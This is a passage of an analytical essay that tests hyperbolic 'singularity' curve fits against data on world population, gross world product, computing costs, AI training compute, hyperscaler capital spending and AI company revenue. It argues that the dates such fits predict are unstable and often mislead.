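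| Fit | Data | Exponent q | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | AD 1–1958 | 0.99 | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | AD 0–1998 | 1.9 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | AD 0–1998 | 1.4 | 2056 |
| Taagepera | 400–1900 | 0.70 | 1980 |
| Nielsen | 10,000–500 BC | 1 (assumed) | about 103 BC |
| Nielsen | 500–1200 | 1 (assumed) | 2013 |
| Nielsen | 1400–1950 | 1 (assumed) | 2037 |
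| Yakovenko | 1700–2000 | 1 | 2030 |

Johansen and Sornette added oscillations to pin down the date, as they had with stock market crashes, and settled on 2052 ± 10. The ten years are how far the date moved when they dropped or added a few points at either end of the series. Seven of the eight versions gave consistent dates, and they left the other, which stopped in 1970, out of the range. When they instead fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the fitted exponent was 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14 respectively. The same trade-off between date and exponent affects AI series.

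Earlier authors had put the date of infinite population between 2005 and 2027. Taagepera thought they had gone wrong by including the twentieth century, when growth was already falling behind the hyperbola. He fitted only data up to 1900 and got 1980. His curve stays within 5% of the average estimates for most of the 1,500 years he fitted, but for 1970 it gives 6.8 billion people, almost twice the true number. He then altered the formula so that population levels off at 10.2 billion. Before 1900 the two versions differ by less than 0.8%, so fifteen centuries of data could not distinguish an infinite population in 1980 from a permanent ceiling. The version with the ceiling has done well since, giving 7.8 billion for 2023, about 3% too low.

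Plain hyperbolas fitted to population data ending in 1900, 1958 and 1998 reach infinity in 1980, 2026 and 2078 respectively. If the hyperbola were the true law, new data should have narrowed the estimates around one date, as von Foerster and his colleagues supposed they would between Charlemagne's time and Napoleon's. The samples differ in other ways too, but later dates are to be expected once growth has fallen below the curve, because a curve refitted to include the shortfall reaches infinity later. Nielsen shows the same pattern within one data set, where his curve for 1400–1950 reaches infinity in 2037 and a single curve for AD 500–2014 does so in 2078.

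Yakovenko gets an early date from recent data because his formula handles the slowdown separately. He replaces the blow-up with a rounded peak:

N = C / √((t*−t)² + τ²)

Here τ is 32 years, and the population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion. He acknowledges that without the rounding, dates of 2040 or 2050 would also fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well. His 2030 date therefore depends on the shape he chose for the peak. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The world's population, growing by 70 million a year, had already passed his maximum by early 2026.

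All these fits nevertheless show superexponential growth, with exponents that imply values of r between about 1.5 and 2.4. Between AD 500 and the 1960s the growth rate rose about thirtyfold, more than any plausible error in the estimates could produce if the true rate were constant. The population record can therefore rule out a single exponential, which a short AI series cannot do, but it never determined the date at which the fitted population becomes infinite.

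### A curve with a limited range

Defenders of the hyperbola reply that it can describe population growth well even though population can't become infinite. Johansen and Sornette compare population to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. In theory, the wobbling becomes infinitely fast at a finite time. Friction prevents that, but the equation still describes most of the motion and correctly predicts an abrupt change. They treated the peak in population growth, about 80 years before their predicted date, as the start of such a change, because 80 years is only 4% of the period they studied. Nielsen classifies population growth as hyperbolic for 89% of the past 12,000 years.

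This is largely fair as a description of the past. Many laws in physics hold over a wide range and fail at its edges. But Nielsen needs three curves to reach 89%, and he placed the gaps after seeing the data. His earliest curve was heading for infinity around 103 BC when growth slowed, so by his own account a population hyperbola had already failed once. A forecast that counts as correct even when the change comes 80 years early gives little guidance on when to expect it.

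A limited range is more useful if one can state the limit in advance. Yakovenko proposes a human lifetime as the approximate lower limit on the population's characteristic growth time (one divided by its growth rate), because people take decades to grow up and have children. On a hyperbola with q = 1, this growth time equals the time left until the blow-up, so it was 300 years three centuries before that date. Von Foerster and his colleagues could have made a similar calculation in 1960. Even the fastest-growing countries have rarely exceeded 4% a year through births alone, and the 1960 curve passes 4% in about 2002, so its last quarter-century is biologically implausible. That limit would still have been four decades too late, because growth turned down in the 1960s at about 2% a year, as parents began to have smaller families.

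## Gross world product since 10,000 BCE

Falling birth rates slowed population growth, but they did not have to slow the world economy as much. Several researchers have therefore fitted accelerating curves to gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. In the most careful fit, the median date for infinite output is 2047.

### Four million people at $400 a year

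No one measured the output of the ancient world, so researchers estimate it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses this method. Its population figures up to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and its world average incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For 10,000 BCE, where the series starts, Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 per person a year at 1990 prices. Multiplying this by an estimated population of 4 million gives a gross world product of $1.6 billion.

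Between the dates with income figures, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. Eighteen of his 24 points before 1820 therefore contain no separate information about income. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, output in the series grows 49-fold and population 42-fold, so nearly all early GWP growth is population growth. The assumption also causes some errors. Average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, but world income per person in the series falls between 1300 and 1400.

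The population figures are rough too. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes McEvedy and Jones as saying that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A database built for climate modelling gives uncertainties of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the researchers who made them copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

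### Chance inside the growth process

Roodman's model is the feedback equation with two additions:

dY/Y = (s·Y^B + δ)·dt + σ·Y^(B/2)·dW

Y is GWP, and B is the feedback exponent minus one (r − 1). The term s·Y^B is the part of the growth rate that depends on GWP, and δ is a constant rate of growth or decay. The last term adds a new random shock, dW, at every instant. Growth is exponential on average when B is zero, and GWP can reach infinity in finite time when B is positive.

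A model with feedback has to include shocks in the growth process itself, where later growth can magnify them. A plague has lasting effects because a smaller economy produces fewer ideas and then grows more slowly. An invention that comes a thousand years early has lasting effects in the other direction. Fitting a smooth curve and treating every deviation as an error would be simpler, but it would imply that a plague lowers one data point and leaves the next unchanged.

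The uneven spacing of the data is another reason. The first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. A continuous-time process gives the right spread of outcomes for any gap, whereas a regression on growth rates, such as Kremer's, uses rules for a decade and a century that are inconsistent with each other. Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories in which B was 0.55. The regression's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his own method.

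Roodman chose the form of the random term because it makes the equation solvable. The quantity Y^(−B) then follows a process that financial economists already use, and output becomes infinite when that quantity reaches zero. But B also controls the size of the shocks, so the model may misstate how random history was. The model also has no separate term for measurement error. Roodman allows for it only by giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

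### The fit and its date

His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That corresponds to r = 1.55, so each doubling of the economy takes about a third less time than the last. A constant growth rate over the whole 12,000 years fits the data far worse. With output starting at its 2019 level, the median blow-up date is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of no blow-up is about 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the equation is correct, which is the main thing in doubt.

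The date depends a good deal on the choice of data:

| Data | B | Median blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one point per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
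| Economist Brad De Long's series, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 moved the projected date of the blow-up from 2031 to 2047, so it came only three years closer in 19 years. The dates projected from fits to world population also moved later once population growth had slowed.

Roodman also ran 10,000 simulated histories forward from 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weaker evidence for his model than it seems, because the simulated histories differ enormously. In a sample of twenty, GWP reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one and had still not done so by 5000 CE in others.

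A stricter check is to fit the model only to the data before each date and see where the next observation falls. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four values from 1990 to 2019 were low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, without runs of high or low values. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicted.

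Roodman reposted the paper in May 2026, but it is still dated June 2020 and its data still end in 2019. The main results are the same. The newer abstract omits the poor fit to the 19th-century surge and to recent decades, which Roodman's other abstract from 2020 mentions and the text still includes. It also contrasts the 2047 date with the common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

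### A few exponential eras

The economist Robin Hanson had already modeled the same history as a sum of exponentials, rather than a smooth acceleration, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000). Each exponential has its own constant growth rate, and the faster ones start so small that they take a long time to contribute noticeably to world output.

| Era | Doubling time | Largest part of output from |
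|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the third era, which seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum to fit. He preferred a version with three eras and an adjustable sharpness for each transition. In that version, farming replaces hunting abruptly, while industry replaces farming so slowly that it passes the halfway mark only in 2020.

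On Hanson's 54 data points, the four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But the exponentials have eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for a hyperbola. An error of 1.8% is also suspiciously small for figures that may be wrong by 75%. Hanson took most of his data from De Long, who had smoothed the early growth rates and filled gaps by interpolation, so the close fit is partly a result of De Long's smoothing.

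A better test used only the data up to 1900. The four exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version predicted 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late.

The table below shows why the data before 1820 can't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. It compares growth over each period in Roodman's series with the rate his fitted equation predicts from output at the start of that period.

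| Period | Actual growth per year | Fitted rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.32% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.40% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.56% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |

From 5000 BCE to 1500, Hanson's constant farming rate of 0.08% a year fits the data at least as well as Roodman's accelerating curve. At that rate the economy only slightly more than doubles in a thousand years, so a 75% error at either end can hide an acceleration or create a false one. Neighbouring points are also not independent. Hanson found waves of 500 to 1,500 years in the deviations from his curve, so the data contain perhaps a dozen separate fluctuations since farming began. If growth accelerates smoothly but with large shocks, its rate will often appear to rise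 in steps.

Roodman's rejection of exponential growth does not help here, because he tested a single growth rate for all of history. Hanson's model has several.

### Garfinkel's critique

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) tests the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. Garfinkel found almost no evidence for this claim.

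Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman took his figures for those years from the same atlas as Kremer, so the problem also affects the first seven points of his series. Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data, including population estimates based on radiocarbon dates. The best-grounded of these were, if anything, slightly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth.

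Without the earliest figures, the case for acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE. In Roodman's series, growth averages 0.04% a year before 1 CE and 0.08% from then until 1500. If output in 1 CE was 1.8 times the estimate, the two rates would be equal. An error that large is just outside the 75% range.

Growth rose around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a trend of accelerating growth that had been under way for millennia. A one-off transition would give no reason to expect another.

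Replying below the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but he did not think discarding them favoured a one-off transition. Growth also accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and a single exponential fits that period "terribly". He added that the idea of separate eras comes from the same kind of guesswork about the past that Garfinkel distrusts. One could fit two exponentials to each region's radiocarbon data, but the break came at a different event each time. Christiano thought a continuous process with random shocks would produce that pattern.

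Roodman replied to the post that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. A growth rate proportional to size means B = 1, but any B above zero leads to a blow-up, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. He also objected that without an explicit model of the errors, one can claim that any curve fits. If the errors come in long runs above or below a curve, the curve has the wrong shape. This standard is fair, but Roodman's own model fails it, because its errors since 1820 come in such runs. He says he is open to growth in episodes for that reason.

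Growth in distinct episodes would not necessarily rule out a singularity. Hanson's preferred version suggests that the next era might double output about every two weeks. Roodman points out that if the era after that were faster by a similar factor, the sequence would still accelerate towards infinity. However, this extrapolates from two or three transitions, and the dates of the oldest are guesses.

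Neither reply resolves the problems with the early data. The blog Cold Takes uses the hyperbola in its argument that this may be the most important century, but even its post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit reasonable "though ambiguous". The remaining data show about 450 years of acceleration, from 1500 to the 1960s. This is good evidence that growth rates can rise a great deal, but either hyperbolic growth or a long one-off transition would have produced it.

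Some economists doubt that even modern productivity grows exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that output per unit of labour and capital rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. That yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so this history also has trend breaks. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that professional forecasts fit constant yearly increases better than exponential growth.

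### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If an economy is on its way to explosive growth, the evidence should include signs of the mechanism behind that growth as well as the curve of total output. Nordhaus (2021) looked for six such signs in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

In Nordhaus's model, the number of workers is constant while information capital, such as computers and software, steadily improves. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace workers with capital. If it is above 1, a growing share of income goes to capital, and growth speeds up because the economy can produce more capital but not more workers. With an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Output stays finite at every date, as in the Type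 I explosions of Aghion and colleagues, so he defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Unclear; it is close to 1 |
| Accelerating productivity growth | No; growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes; by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
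| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | No |

Nordhaus extrapolated the trends for the two positive signs linearly and found that they would reach the levels associated with 20% growth in about a century or more.

These tests are good evidence that no such acceleration was under way when he made them, but weaker evidence about when one would happen. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. He gets the year 2100 by assuming that capital's share keeps rising at its pace since 2000. Someone who expects AI to replace workers much faster than earlier software did will reject that assumption. But if AI does so, capital's share should also rise much faster, so repeating the test with new data would still be useful.

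### Growth since 1960

The most reliable part of the GWP series fits the hyperbola worst. The world economy grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. According to Roodman's fitted equation, its growth rate should have more than tripled, from 2.2% to 7.1% a year.

| Decade | Actual growth per year | Fitted rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970s | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980s | 3.1% | 3.5% |
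| 1990s | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000s | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

As with population, growth started far above the fitted rate and fell below it only after a long decline. The world economy doubled in the 15 years to 1977, then in 23 years, then in 19. If growth had followed the hyperbola, each doubling would have taken a third less time than the one before. The equation implies growth of almost 10% a year by 2026. Actual growth since 2019 has been closer to 3%, excluding the pandemic slump and rebound.

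Hanson's model of four exponentials did better. It has output growing at a constant 4.7% a year in the industrial era, and De Long's data include an allowance for better products that adds about 0.7 points to the measured rate. Hanson's preferred version did worse because it implies growth of about 5.5% in 2020 and more after that. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) describes the growth rate as settling towards a constant in recent years, so that world output is approaching ordinary exponential growth.

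Defenders of the hyperbola see the slowdown as a pause. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady. In standard growth models, it is steady only because the modeller assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate independently of output. If every input depends on output, growth almost always accelerates or collapses. When Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that production depletes to his model, accelerating growth uses up the resources and output falls to zero.

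*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) attributes the pause more specifically to the demographic transition. Higher output stopped leading to more people, which weakened the feedback and made growth steady. If AI could do the work of people, higher output could once more expand the supply of labour, and growth might accelerate again, perhaps beyond 30% a year.

This explains both the long acceleration and the steady decades, but it weakens the forecast. A pause of unspecified length is compatible with any growth record, and the 2047 date is calculated as if there were no pause. If Davidson is right, the date of any new acceleration depends on when machines can replace workers, which cannot be inferred from past world output.

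## Computing power, AI investment and AI revenue

How soon machines can replace workers depends partly on how fast computing gets cheaper, and data on the price of computing go back more than a century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He reported that the points curved upward even on a logarithmic plot. By his account, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. He concluded that computing grows as a double exponential.

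### Kurzweil's formula and its forecast

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, derived this curve from a small model. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and N is the amount of resources people devote to computing:

V = c₁W, dW/dt = c₂NV, N = c₃e^(c₄t)

The first two equations form a feedback loop, in which knowledge improves computers and better computers add to knowledge. If N were constant, this loop would have a feedback exponent of 1 and W would grow exponentially. W grows faster than that only because N rises, so the acceleration comes from growing budgets. The rise in N is an assumption of the model.

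His fitted curve for calculations per second per $1,000 is

S = 10^(6·3.4^((year−1900)/100) − 11)

In the model, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century and is proportional to N, the resources going into computing. Those resources should therefore also have risen only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. But world output grew 37-fold over that century in the data Hanson used, and spending on computing must have grown far more. Either each dollar contributed much less over time, or something else caused the acceleration.

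The formula also forecasts that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, which Kurzweil took to be the capacity of a human brain. Epoch AI estimates that the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 delivered 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, counting each operation once for every bit it handles. That makes about 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000, or 2% of the forecast for 2023. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 raises the share to about 3%. Under the formula, computing per dollar would more than double every year in the mid-2020s, but it has grown about 49% a year since 2023. At that pace, the average chip would reach Kurzweil's figure in the mid-2030s.

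### Six technologies and four curves

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the acceleration more formally. They used six series that two earlier researchers, Koh and Magee, had compiled: information storage, transmission and calculation, each measured both as raw performance and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had fitted a constant growth rate to each. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted

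y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

which becomes an exponential as λ approaches zero. Differentiating it gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), so it is the feedback equation again, with r = 1 − λ. They also allowed neighbouring points to share errors, which a simple regression does not.

In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, so r was above 1 and doubling times were shrinking. A single exponential therefore does not fit a century of information technology data. However, the estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful, and other accelerating curves fitted about as well.

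Two of these rivals were Kurzweil's double exponential and a broken exponential, which joins two exponentials at a trend break. On BIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters, the broken exponential did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola did better than the double exponential in four. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences much too small to determine which model was right.

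They disliked the broken exponential anyway, because someone who allows one break has no reason to rule out another. But the history of computers makes breaks plausible. *What Next?*, a 1999 lecture by the computer scientist Jim Gray, describes three growth curves: performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate electronic components, and every year from 1985 with chips that hold many thousands of transistors. Gray's early doubling time is more than twice Kurzweil's for roughly the same decades, which suggests that the oldest figures are uncertain.

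*The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) defended the hyperbola as a warning that some fundamental change must come before the date of the singularity. This follows if the trend is hyperbolic, but the paper's comparison could not establish that it is.

Even a true hyperbola would not prove that better computers speed up research. An appendix to the longer paper derives the same family of curves without this feedback, from the timing of inventions. In the derivation, each invention needs many components and is complete only when the last one is ready. With some assumptions about cost, performance then follows a hyperbola if there is a latest possible date for completion. This is hard to accept as an explanation because that condition builds the singularity into the assumptions.

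### Prices since the fits

Koh and Magee's data ended in 2004. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) extended the series on computing per dollar and found that it was still growing exponentially, but several other series had slowed. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004. Memory chip capacity had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drive storage had been getting cheaper exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011, and prices had stayed comparatively flat since.

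For AI chips, the growth rate of performance per dollar depends heavily on the dates chosen. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The apparent sharp acceleration within those three years disappears over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, or growth of 49% a year over nine years. A fit to all quarters from 2023 to 2025 gives the same 49%, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%.

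### The 3.4-month doubling

Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the growth in the computing power that companies use to train AI. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months since 2012. That is an 11-fold increase each year, or about 300,000-fold in just over five years.

Jaime Sevilla, now the director of Epoch AI, and his colleagues assembled a longer series of data on training compute in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. In late 2015, a group of models appeared that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others.

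The period OpenAI studied began before that jump and ended after it, so its growth rate combined a trend with a one-off change. If the jump contributed a factor of 10 to the 300,000-fold rise, the remaining growth implies a doubling time of 4.2 months. A factor of 100 would imply 5.4 months, close to the doubling time in the longer series. The jump was a real increase in compute, but a forecaster who extended the 3.4-month trend assumed that similar jumps would keep coming.

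Since 2020, compute has grown more slowly than OpenAI's rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year (with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold), or doubled every 5.2 months. The compute used for leading models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, but at OpenAI's rate it would have risen more than a million-fold.

Growth in training compute accelerated around 2010 and again in late 2015, then stayed roughly steady for years. A smooth superexponential fitted in 2018 would have failed to predict that steady growth. The present rate also depends partly on training runs getting longer, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI finds that the duration of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If durations stop rising and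 nothing else changes, compute growth will drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the total grows by taking a larger share of it, but Epoch AI warns that this may end within a few years, once their share is large. A company whose share doubled each year would go from a tenth of the world's computing power to all of it in a little over three years.

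The measured growth of computing capacity also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold.

### Capital spending

Companies record spending on chips and the data centres that house them as capital spending, or capex. The oldest total here is a rough figure from Voronoi, a site for data graphics, which puts the combined capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly figures from 2020 for the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres.

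| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1,100 | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | 1,200 | +9% |

The growth rate of spending rises three years in a row, from 2024 to 2026. A hyperbola matching the 2024 and 2026 growth rates would reach infinite spending in early 2031, but the forecasters expect spending to level off at a little over $1 trillion.

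Over a longer period, however, the growth rate of spending barely rose, from about 32% a year between 2015 and 2020 to 34% a year between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds growth of 70% a year for these four companies and Oracle, but that fit starts in the second quarter of 2023, near the bottom of a dip. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* notes that Meta and Amazon's cloud business both cut their spending that year. Some of the later growth made up for those cuts. The increase planned for 2026 is too large to be explained by them and is the best evidence in this series that growth has departed from its old rate.

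Expectations can change a budget substantially before AI itself changes. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported the plans of four companies. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put the total at $695–725 billion after the first quarter, and the plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* in October add up to about $740 billion. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Executives can also lower their plans. Microsoft slowed construction in late 2024 and told investors that its spending growth would ease, then reversed this a quarter later.

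How much a company can spend also depends on how much it can borrow. Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' operating cash flow was growing 23% a year, while their capex, counting only cash payments, was growing 70%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported in June that the five had already raised $255 billion from shares and bonds that year, more than twice the total for 2025. Epoch AI's trends implied that capex would exceed cash flow at Alphabet, Google's parent company, from early 2027 and at Meta from late 2027. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported that both had reached that point by October 2026. Capex can grow faster than the business behind it while credit is easy, then stop growing when credit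 tightens, even if AI keeps improving.

Capex also measures spending, and the amount of computing each dollar buys varies. By spring 2026 the companies were complaining about soaring component prices, so part of the increase in spending bought no extra capacity. Companies also define capex differently. Some include leased equipment and others don't, and a $27 billion Meta project in Louisiana is in a separate entity off Meta's balance sheet. Amazon's total includes nearly $40 billion for warehouses, trucks and other assets outside its cloud business.

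Still, growth in spending and falling chip prices together explain the growth in computing power surprisingly well. Spending grows 1.7-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so the computing power bought each year should grow about 2.5-fold, which matches the growth Epoch AI measures in chip sales. If spending had to follow cash flow instead, the same calculation would give 1.8-fold growth. Neither calculation depends on AI having sped up research.

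### How steady growth adds up to acceleration

Revenue should be a better sign of usefulness than capex, because customers pay for what AI does for them now. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), he calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. So far in 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

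These figures look superexponential. But Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. A sum of exponentials with different growth rates always accelerates. If company i has share sᵢ of the total and a constant growth rate gᵢ, the growth rate of the total is

g = Σ sᵢgᵢ

and because the faster companies gain share,

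dg/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − g)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the companies' growth rates, weighted by each company's share of the total. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the companies grow at the same rate or one company makes up the whole total. The total's growth rate therefore rises until the fastest-growing company dominates, then settles at that company's rate.

The table below shows revenue for two companies that each grow at a constant rate. The slow one starts at 97 and triples every year, and the fast one starts at 3 and grows tenfold every year.

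| Year | Slow company | Fast company | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 3 | 100 | |
| 1 | 291 | 30 | 321 | 3.2× |
| 2 | 873 | 300 | 1,173 | 3.7× |
| 3 | 2,619 | 3,000 | 5,619 | 4.8× |
| 4 | 7,857 | 30,000 | 37,857 | 6.7× |
| 5 | 23,571 | 300,000 | 323,571 | 8.5× |
| 6 | 70,713 | 3,000,000 | 3,070,713 | 9.5× |

Neither company has any feedback, but the total's doubling time still falls from about seven months to under four. An analyst could fit a hyperbola to the first five years of totals and get a date for infinite revenue, but the total never grows more than tenfold a year.

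This effect explains only part of Todd's figures, which rise faster than the table's. Given the 4.7-fold growth of 2025, constant annual growth of three- to fourfold at OpenAI and tenfold at Anthropic would make the total grow 5.5- to 6.6-fold in 2026, but Todd measured an eightfold pace. The rest comes from Anthropic's growth speeding up. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this was unlikely to last, because there was not enough computing power to serve that many customers. He expected it to become clear over the next few months whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold or slow to OpenAI's rate once it had less market share left to win.

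Later figures for OpenAI show no acceleration. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That is almost three times as much as a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of Todd's range. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue, which extends the most recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. Threefold annual growth would have added 20% in that time. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly.

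Many outlets reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios later explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The change of method raised OpenAI's revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion with no extra sales. That 40% increase equals almost four months of growth at its usual rate. If the $70 billion were added to a series that used the older method, revenue would appear to accelerate, then collapse when the $50 billion was added. Combining each company's own figures also makes total revenue appear to grow faster, because Anthropic is the faster-growing company and its method gives it a larger share of the total than OpenAI's method would.

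Something similar could have happened in the long computing series. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting machines, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. If each technology improved at its own constant exponential rate, each would be a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and the records would follow whichever line was highest. That path can only bend upward, because a later technology must improve faster to overtake an earlier one. A series of ordinary exponentials could therefore have produced a century of shortening doubling times.

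### Money loops and research loops

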